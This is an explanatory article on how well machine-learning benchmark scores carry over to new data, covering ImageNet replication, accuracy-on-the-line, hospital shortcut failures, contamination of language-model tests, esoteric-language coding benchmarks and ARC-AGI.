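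In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another. They used OPT and OLMo2 language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each model up to 128 training examples from either the SNLI or MNLI dataset, then tested it on seven other datasets.

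The largest models trained on SNLI show why a single test can mislead. On held-out SNLI questions, OPT scored 96.1% and OLMo2 scored 98.0%. On SciTail, which is based on science exams, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 only 60.7%. The order reversed on PAWS, which uses scrambled word order to make sentences misleadingly similar. OLMo2 scored 69.6%, while OPT scored 49.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

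A model that improves on its training task will often improve on other tests too, which would make their scores correlated. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect. They measured accuracy at many points during training and predicted the score on each OOD test from the in-domain score, the accuracy on held-out data from the training dataset. They then calculated how far the actual score was from the prediction:

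e = actual OOD score − score predicted from in-domain accuracy.

Suppose that at one point in training, a model's in-domain accuracy predicts scores of 70% on test A and 60% on test B, but the model scores 74% and 57%. The differences, e, are +4 and −3 percentage points. If the two differences usually have opposite signs during training, they are negatively correlated, so when the model does better than predicted on A, it tends to do worse than predicted on B.

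Correlations between out-of-distribution (OOD) tests followed no stable pattern. The same two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent. An unexpectedly good result on one OOD test therefore did not reliably predict a good result on another.

The study covers one task and models that are small by current standards. It follows each model during training, so it doesn't directly show how well models' ranking on one test predicts their ranking on another. The analysis deliberately removed the effect of in-domain accuracy, so even given its results, a strong model might well beat a weak one on most tests. The remaining variation may also be partly noise, which would make the correlations less stable.

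Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, but a model with a better average score can still be much worse on some kinds of input. Suppose model A correctly identifies 95% of animals in new pastures and 40% of those on beaches, while model B identifies 90% and 60%. On a test with nine pasture photographs for every beach photograph, A scores 89.5% and B scores 87%, although A is 20 points worse on beaches.

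In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of cases in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They found such groups, some of which contained more than half of the OOD test cases. Such a search can find some groups by chance, but the images or texts within a group also had something recognisable in common.

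A buyer usually needs to know how a model performs on one or a few new distributions, such as patients at a second hospital or next year's customers. The lack of a universal out-of-distribution test is therefore less serious if the buyer can say which cases to expect.

### Cases that nobody has thought of or labelled

Testers often learn about a shortcut only after it has misled them. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. To run that control, the researchers first had to think of smell as a possible explanation.

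Knowing about a shortcut may not be enough to prevent it, because a system can infer the same information from other data. An Amazon hiring tool learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names didn't solve the problem, since the tool could infer a person's sex from the name of a women's college.

Lists of known shortcuts are also short. Štefánik and colleagues found seven in earlier work on question answering, three for the sentence task that Boglioni and colleagues used, and one for learning from examples in a prompt. They warn that known shortcuts are only a small part of the ways models fail. A model that passes tests for every known shortcut may still rely on one that nobody has described.

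Even when testers have the new inputs, they may not have the right answers. Some methods estimate accuracy without those answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets and found that they worked for certain shifts, such as artificial damage to images, but not for all real ones.

The obvious way to measure performance outside the training distribution is to label a random sample of cases once the system is in use. With 100 labelled cases and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. This requires no theory of distribution shift, because the sample comes from the cases the system actually handles. But users are exposed to any mistakes the system makes before the results arrive, and some correct labels take up to two years to obtain, as with interval cancers in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

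Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare cases. If a dangerous case occurs once in every 1,000 uses, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and the sample would need about 3,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance. Testers can look for such cases deliberately, but only if they have some idea of what to look for.

### When an OOD test becomes training data

Whether a test is out of distribution depends on the model's training data as well as on the test. If a developer adds photographs of cows on beaches to the training data, the beach test is no longer out of distribution for the next model, even if none of the added photographs come from the test.

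For many language models, outsiders can't tell whether a test is out of distribution. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting whether their models had already seen the test data, and the results were mostly inconclusive. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them directly was still harder than the researchers expected. They did find signs that the models had not simply memorised the tests.

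Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution tests that are difficult for most current models, so testers have to replace them as models improve. Their example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense designed to avoid the shortcuts that the open-ended Turing test allowed. When language models began to score suspiciously well on it, researchers found that it contained more shortcuts than its designers had realised.

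Training on a former OOD test can still improve a system. A farmer whose cows wander onto the beach benefits if the developer trains the system on beach photographs, even if this makes the benchmark less informative. But the system may have learned only that grass or sea means "cow". A system using that rule would pass both the old test and the beach test but fail on cows in snow. To check whether the system recognises cows by their shape, testers need photographs with another new background, and each round of testing takes time and money.

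### What is impossible and what is only expensive

Nobody can tell two rules apart using only data on which they always agree, and nobody can guarantee a low error rate on new data without labels from it or assumptions about it. Labelled cases from the new distribution solve both problems, apart from sampling error.

No test can certify a system for every possible distribution. Unless the system is right about every input, someone can construct a distribution made up entirely of its mistakes. For a particular hospital or company, though, the variety of possible shifts mainly adds work, because testers need a separate sample for each setting they care about.

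Testers can usually get missing labels by spending more, but spending more won't speed up an outcome that takes two years to appear. Cases that nobody has imagined are harder, since testers can't deliberately include them in a test. They can only sample widely, watch the system in use and limit the harm from mistakes. A test may also become training data. Testers can address this by writing new items or keeping some private, which is a recurring expense.

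Ordinary testing also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Researchers can check this by collecting and labelling new cases, then comparing the scores on them with the old scores.

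## How scores have carried over to newly collected data

The best-known check of this kind concerns ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which image classifiers competed for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the procedure behind the first. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in roughly the same years, and showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48. The workers picked the photographs that matched a given category, such as "goldfish". At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 categories, the team then chose ten images with about the same selection frequencies as the original test images. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in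 ten categories. Students had labelled the original images, and two of the researchers labelled the new ones.

Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The drops ranged from 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and from 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On a more lenient metric, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its top five guesses, the best ImageNet model's drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

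The order of the models hardly changed. The original leader came third on the new ImageNet test and the original number four came first, but those two had been only 0.4 points apart. The models in 21st, 30th, 64th and 65th place kept their positions exactly. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score 57.5%. Both scores are much lower, but the gap between the models grows slightly, from 10 points to about 11.

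### Why the scores fell

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. The results also count against overfitting, which was the obvious explanation because researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for almost ten years. Later models had been through more of this tuning, so overfitting should have inflated their old scores the most and made their gains smaller on new images. But each point gained on the old test was worth 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that these ratios would not show whether reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

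They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder, and tested this by choosing images from the same Flickr pool in other ways. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used the ten images per category that workers had picked most often, 3.2 points lower when they used images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 11.8 points lower with the matched frequencies. All three sets had correct labels, but the choice among them moved the average score by 14 points, about as much as the range of scores among the networks that came after AlexNet.

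The drop was still puzzling, because the matched images were supposed to be as easy as the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of it to the small number of workers per image. Suppose that 80% of all workers would select any given ImageNet photograph, and that the Flickr pool contains some photographs like that and four times as many that only 50% would select. With ten workers per image, an 80% image gets exactly eight votes about 30% of the time, and a 50% image about 4% of the time. Because there are more of them, the 50% images still make up 37% of the Flickr images with eight votes. A researcher who matches images by their votes would believe that the new set has an average selection frequency of 80%, when the true figure is about 69%.

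Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The original ImageNet photographs had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, while the new images meant to match them had 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So most of the drop came from how researchers had picked the new images. This makes the models look better than the first result suggested, but it also means that an ImageNet score depends heavily on details of data cleaning that few readers would think to ask about.

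The newly collected images may be harder for models but not for people. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people classified the new images about as well as the old ones.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers soon found similar lines for larger changes in the data. They usually plot accuracy on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 50% to 84% is therefore as large as the step from 84% to 97.7%, which suits a quantity that can't go above 100%.

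Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why a line might appear on this scale. Suppose each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a model's chance of getting an image right is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, its accuracy on the whole test is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

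On the probit scale, this accuracy is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill. Accuracy on one test is therefore a linear function of accuracy on another on this scale, even if the tests have different values of μ and σ. Suppose the new images are hard enough to lower every model's accuracy by 0.4 on the probit scale. An accuracy of 60% then falls to 44%, 80% falls to 67%, and 95% falls to 89%. The better models lose fewer percentage points, as they did on the new ImageNet test, although the increase in difficulty is the same for every model.

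In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds by comparing the in-distribution accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models with their out-of-distribution accuracy on various other datasets. A line fitted to the two accuracies accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years, where the score was accuracy in the worst region. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern neural networks. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

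Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracy on new data was far from equal to their accuracy on the original test data, but highly predictable from it. This relationship is much more regular than one would expect from Ben-David and colleagues' error bounds.

They prove that models' old and new accuracies must fall along a line in one idealised case. The data form two round clouds of points, one for each answer, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. On the new data, the centres of the clouds are α times as far apart, the clouds are γ times as wide, and everything also moves somewhat in a random direction. If the data have many dimensions, a model's new accuracy on the probit scale is close to α/γ times its old one. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of what the models have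 learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates this condition because it changes the feature the models rely on.

### Effective robustness

If a line fits most models, a developer who claims to have built a robust model needs to show more than a high OOD score, since any model that is good on familiar data will have one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) proposes a measure called effective robustness:

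effective robustness = OOD accuracy − the OOD accuracy that the line predicts.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the old images will get 68.6% on the new ones. If the model got 73% instead, its effective robustness would be the difference, about 4.4 points.

A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model less accurate. Suppose it lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the old images and from 68.6% to 60% on the new ones. The line predicts 57.5% on the new images for a model with 70% on the old ones, so the technique has added 2.5 points of effective robustness, even though accuracy on the new images has fallen by 8.6 points. The paper therefore also compares each model with the same model without the technique, and calls the change in out-of-distribution accuracy relative robustness. Few of the 204 models in the study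 had gains on both measures, and none had large gains on both.

Training on other data sometimes helps. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on photographs from wildlife cameras. These networks followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. One conjecture is that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints prepares a model for cameras in new places. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, training on ImageNet first raised both accuracies, but the models stayed on the same line as those trained without it.

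Larger models do not automatically have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on disturbances of gradually increasing strength. Larger models lost less accuracy, but this was because they were better at ordinary images. When the researchers controlled for in-distribution accuracy, size no longer helped, and in one family of models its remaining correlation with OOD accuracy was −0.36.

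### Estimating accuracy without labels

To forecast with the line, a tester needs its slope and height, and measuring those takes labelled data from the new distribution. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate them without those labels. Two models agree on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so a tester can measure agreement without knowing the right answer. Across pairs of neural networks, agreement on the new data also formed a line when plotted against agreement on the old data. Whenever the accuracy line fitted closely, the two lines had almost the same slope and height.

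A tester can therefore run a collection of models on both datasets, fit the agreement line, and use it to convert each model's known accuracy into an estimate for the new data. For the satellite images, with x as the old value on the probit scale, the two lines were

agreement: 0.954x − 0.121
accuracy: 0.952x − 0.163.

For a model that scores 60% on the old images, the agreement line gives an estimate of 54.8% on the new ones, and the accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 53.1%. Where such lines existed, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of two points or less.

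A tester can also tell without labels when not to trust the method's estimate, because agreement is widely scattered around the line. On images of breast tissue from a new hospital, the line accounted for only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

*ODP-Bench*, which compared ten label-free methods, shows the risk of ignoring the warning. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the agreement method ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was −0.637 on the tissue images and −0.530 on the CheXpert chest X-rays, so a hospital that followed the method's ranking would have tended to choose the worse models. Another method uses labelled old data to set a confidence threshold, then predicts a model's accuracy from the share of new cases above that threshold. Its correlation was 0.993 on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.052 on the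 chest X-rays.

The methods failed worst on groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one portrait dataset, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women. Models trained on it tend to confidently label blond men as not blond, so their confidence doesn't indicate their accuracy. The methods mostly worked when the researchers split a different dataset into groups that no such shortcut affected. A tester usually won't know which situation applies.

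When a developer makes several versions of a large pretrained model by briefly training it on a task, the versions share most of their training and may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement uninformative. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the method still works if each version starts with a different random final layer, or if the versions come from models pretrained on different data.

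### When the line breaks or reverses

The tissue images are the clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' results. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The line also fit poorly for some artificial distortions. It accounted for only 44% of the variation when the researchers added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images.

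The correlation can even be negative, as Teney, Lin and colleagues found on the same tissue images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, saving a copy after each of ten passes through the data, which made 1,000 models. Among copies of one network, those with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one, so choosing by the familiar score would tend to pick a worse model for the new hospital. The pattern was clearer when they deliberately trained models to rely on different features.

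Earlier studies had compared many network designs, each at the end of its training. When Teney and colleagues kept only the copies from the tenth training pass and plotted all ten networks together, the negative correlation disappeared. They found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets, including one for classifying the abstracts of scientific papers from different years into 172 subjects. The ordinary models differed little in their accuracy on familiar data, so the trade-off often arises in choosing which copy of a model to keep. Developers commonly keep the one with the best score on familiar data.

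Faulty labels may be another cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A model that memorises a mislabelled example has to use some irrelevant detail, which may cause errors on new data.

The line may hold in many datasets because shortcuts rarely do much harm in practice, or because these datasets leave the shortcuts intact, which was the earlier objection. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions are met. Most of the leading datasets it audited still have the line. It recommends using events that changed the data from outside, such as a pandemic, to build better tests.

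The line can still be useful despite this objection. A company that wants to classify next year's satellite images cares about the changes next year will bring, and if those changes don't affect a shortcut the model relies on, the shortcut will keep working.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of models learning shortcuts that fail on new data. Stanford HAI describes a system for detecting collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes. Doctors insert those tubes after making the diagnosis, so the system could miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

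The pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals comes from a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, who trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Guessing would give 0.5. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data, so recognising the hospital could have produced most of the original score.

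Epic, which makes hospital records software, reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis warning system. The system was already in wide use when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had it. Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

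The gap depended partly on the cutoff time for counting predictions. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the system did about as well as guessing. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from records of what doctors were already doing, such as ordering tests. Testing the system at a new hospital would not by itself reveal this problem, because doctors order tests there too.

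MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes in more detail how Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups that an average score hides. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them on data from another. The best model in the first setting could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or conditions of the lining of the lungs.

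A model can have higher average accuracy than another and still be less accurate for most patients. Suppose model A is right for 80% of patients in one group and model B for 82%, while in a second group A is right for 96% and B for 78%. If the first group makes up three quarters of the hospital's patients, A scores 84% overall and B scores 81%, although B is better for the larger group. The researchers looked for groups where the ranking reversed, so these percentages describe the worst groups they could find, and a typical department would see smaller reversals. They left out the images that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for misleading ones.

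### New questions for language models

Tests for language models are easier to rebuild, because software can write the new questions. *YourBench* (2025) generated questions in the style of the knowledge test MMLU from source documents in seven subjects, then tested eight models on the old and new versions. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order by average score. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, however, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30. The correlation may be low partly because difficulty rose more in some subjects than in others, but it is still a reason not to choose a model for one subject by an overall ranking like this one.

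*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions without changing their content. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. On older benchmarks, more models tended to do better on the original wording than on the paraphrases. This trend would be expected if the models had seen the original questions in training, but it was not statistically significant.

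Model rankings are less stable when the new test is only related to the old one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The researchers then gave every model practice at the task, using a method that requires no separate training examples. This made the two rankings much more alike, so some of the disagreement had come from unequal preparation.

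The mix of questions can also favour particular developers. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for questions on which one family of models did better than its overall performance would predict. The researchers split the models into two halves, with no developer in both, and picked out the 20% of questions that showed the strongest effect in each half. The two lists overlapped by 31.5% to 38.5%, compared with 20% expected by chance, so part of the effect is real. The effect need not change the ranking, however, and on the commonsense test WinoGrande these questions did not cause an unusual number of reversals between models with nearly equal scores.

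### Hardt on rankings and levels

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues from results like these that a benchmark's ranking of models tends to hold on other data, while the scores do not. He concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly through their rankings. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

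His best evidence comes from *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), which goes well beyond rebuilding a test set. Salaudeen and Hardt used noisy web images to assemble a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount. This shows that ImageNet was a good way to find out which designs learn well. It is weaker evidence about which finished model to buy, because a buyer doesn't retrain the model on new data. The hospitals in the tissue study needed finished models that would work on unfamiliar slides, and scores on familiar slides were a poor guide even to how the models would rank.

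Hardt himself thinks that rankings have become less reliable for language models. One reason is the unequal preparation described above. Another is that many leaderboards combine a variety of tasks, and some ways of combining them let the presence of other models change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4, while model B has 5. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, pushing A down to fourth. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks prevents this reversal, but gives the most influence to tasks with widely spread scores.

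Even a perfectly reliable ranking is not enough for some of the decisions people base on benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes a relative score, which helps a developer choose a direction, from an absolute score, which somebody else might use to decide whether a system is safe to allow. A team choosing between two network designs needs only a relative score, but a hospital deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alarm needs to know how many patients it will miss. An alarm that missed two thirds of patients with sepsis would not be good enough, even if it ranked first among several.

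## Testing novelty in models trained on much of the public web

It is easy to tell whether a hospital is new to a classifier trained on scans from two hospitals. It is much harder to tell what is new to a large language model, because its training data are vast and mostly undisclosed. Later stages of training add practice on many kinds of task, some of which software generates in bulk. A model can also learn during a session by searching the web, reading a manual, running a program to see what happens or keeping notes, so a task that was unfamiliar at the start may be familiar by the end.

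Researchers can't directly compare a test with the training distribution, so they use substitutes. They test models on items that appeared after training, altered versions of known items, familiar tasks in a rare format, games with unpublished rules, and unsolved problems. Each substitute rules out only some of the ways a model could recall an answer.

### Recent items and altered items

A model without web access can't have memorised an item that appeared after its developer collected the training data. OpenAI relied on this when it retested its models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39.0% on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

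Scores may have dropped on the newer vulnerabilities because the models had read about the older ones, the concern that led OpenAI to run the second test. The newer ones may also be harder to exploit. The scores alone can't separate these explanations, so OpenAI would need to compare old and new vulnerabilities that take human experts about the same time to exploit. The drop therefore doesn't measure memorisation, but each success on a recent vulnerability is good evidence against memorisation. During the test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

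Altering old test questions is easier than waiting for new ones. In 2024 researchers at Apple released GSM-Symbolic, which put new names and numbers into questions from the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Most models of the time did worse on the altered questions, and much worse when a question included an irrelevant detail. When one question mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five from the total. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites another 2024 study, in which changing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by up to 13%.

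Developers have long since replaced those models, but small changes can still affect newer ones. Random typos lowered the MMLU score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small model, by about five points.

A small drop doesn't show that a model has memorised little. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 85% of questions like those on a test and has memorised a share m of the originals. If the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score on the originals is

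m + (1 − m) × 0.85.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to two thirds of a test and can solve 85% of questions of the same type without having memorised them. It would score 95% on the test. Changing the numbers in the questions would lower its score by only ten points, because it could have solved most of the memorised questions anyway. The resulting 85% can be used to predict how the model will do on new questions of the same type. But the altered questions can be solved by the same methods as the originals, so they don't show whether the model could find a method it had never seen.

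### Familiar problems in obscure programming languages

Sharma and Chopra changed the format much more drastically. They wrote 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which are strange by design. Each solution had to pass six tests. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers stored there. A Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program is the script of a play.

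The models' training data could not be inspected, so the number of public projects on GitHub served as a proxy for how much of each language it contained. GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. Hardly anybody uses Brainfuck or Shakespeare for paid work, so model developers have little reason to train on them.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where programs are laid out on a grid. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels, and none solved any in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which could easily be chance.

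An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* said that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The fuller paper claims more cautiously that the gap between scores in ordinary and esoteric programming languages comes mainly from a lack of training data.

### Missing reasoning or missing familiarity

The models could work out the algorithms, since they did so in Python. They may have done worse in the esoteric languages because they knew too little about them, or because the languages are hard for anybody to write. Sharma and Chopra argue against the second explanation by pointing to harder things that AI systems have done, such as winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a person who can prove a difficult theorem may make mistakes in a long Brainfuck program, because it is easy to lose track of what is stored where.

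Their GitHub counts don't match the scores well either. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 (125 to 86), yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could establish the cause. Researchers could, for example, invent several small languages of equal complexity, train a model on different amounts of each, and compare its scores.

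A follow-up study suggests that a lack of reasoning ability is unlikely, at least in the best models. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. On average, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

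These two models often wrote Python programs to generate code in Brainfuck, an unusual programming language, rather than writing it directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 failed with a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program it wrote directly, then passed with a generated one of 24,500 bytes. The Python program could name memory cells and reuse routines, so the model no longer had to keep track of everything itself.

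GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck show how much the conditions matter. It solved 2.5% of the problems in a single reply and 6.2% with up to five rounds of feedback. With the full set of tools, it solved 36% when the researchers forbade generated code and 99% when they allowed it. The two papers' conditions also differ in other ways, so these figures only roughly show the effect of each change. Still, the model could reason about Brainfuck despite scoring 2.5%. It lacked the fluency to write long programs without mistakes, and got round this by using a language it knew well to generate them.

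Tools did not help every model. Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3% with them, although it was within three points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Sharma and colleagues also tried explaining the successful strategy to weaker models. A written description left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, but it solved 64 when given ready-made Python routines for generating code, which it had not been able to build itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only seven even with the routines.

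Many companies have in-house languages or configuration files that are not on the web. A model's score without tools could greatly understate how well it would handle these, and scores on SWE-bench Verified could be a poor guide to which agent will adapt to them.

### Chollet's argument for ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by supplying enough knowledge or practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Suppose two systems each solve 90% of one kind of puzzle, one after seeing ten examples and the other after a million. They get equal results on a test that records only the final score, but the first will probably do better on a different kind of puzzle.

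Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and should require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the benchmark's first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. It adds that larger language models did little better until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made rapid progress. The foundation released a harder second version of the benchmark in 2025, and that year's contest winner scored 24.03% on it, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*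 (2026).

The foundation doubts that high scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI came only from an ability to learn new rules. The private puzzles were the same kind as the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC-AGI does, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark. Gemini 3 had almost certainly been trained on ARC material, but this doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

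Even a very small model can do fairly well on ARC-AGI puzzles when trained on nothing else. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training one from scratch in an hour and a half. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the puzzles themselves. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

For the third version, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can choose from a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and has to find out what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1%.

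### What the harness changed

Eight months later a model scored 100%, but part of the rise came from a change of harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games, even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much output.

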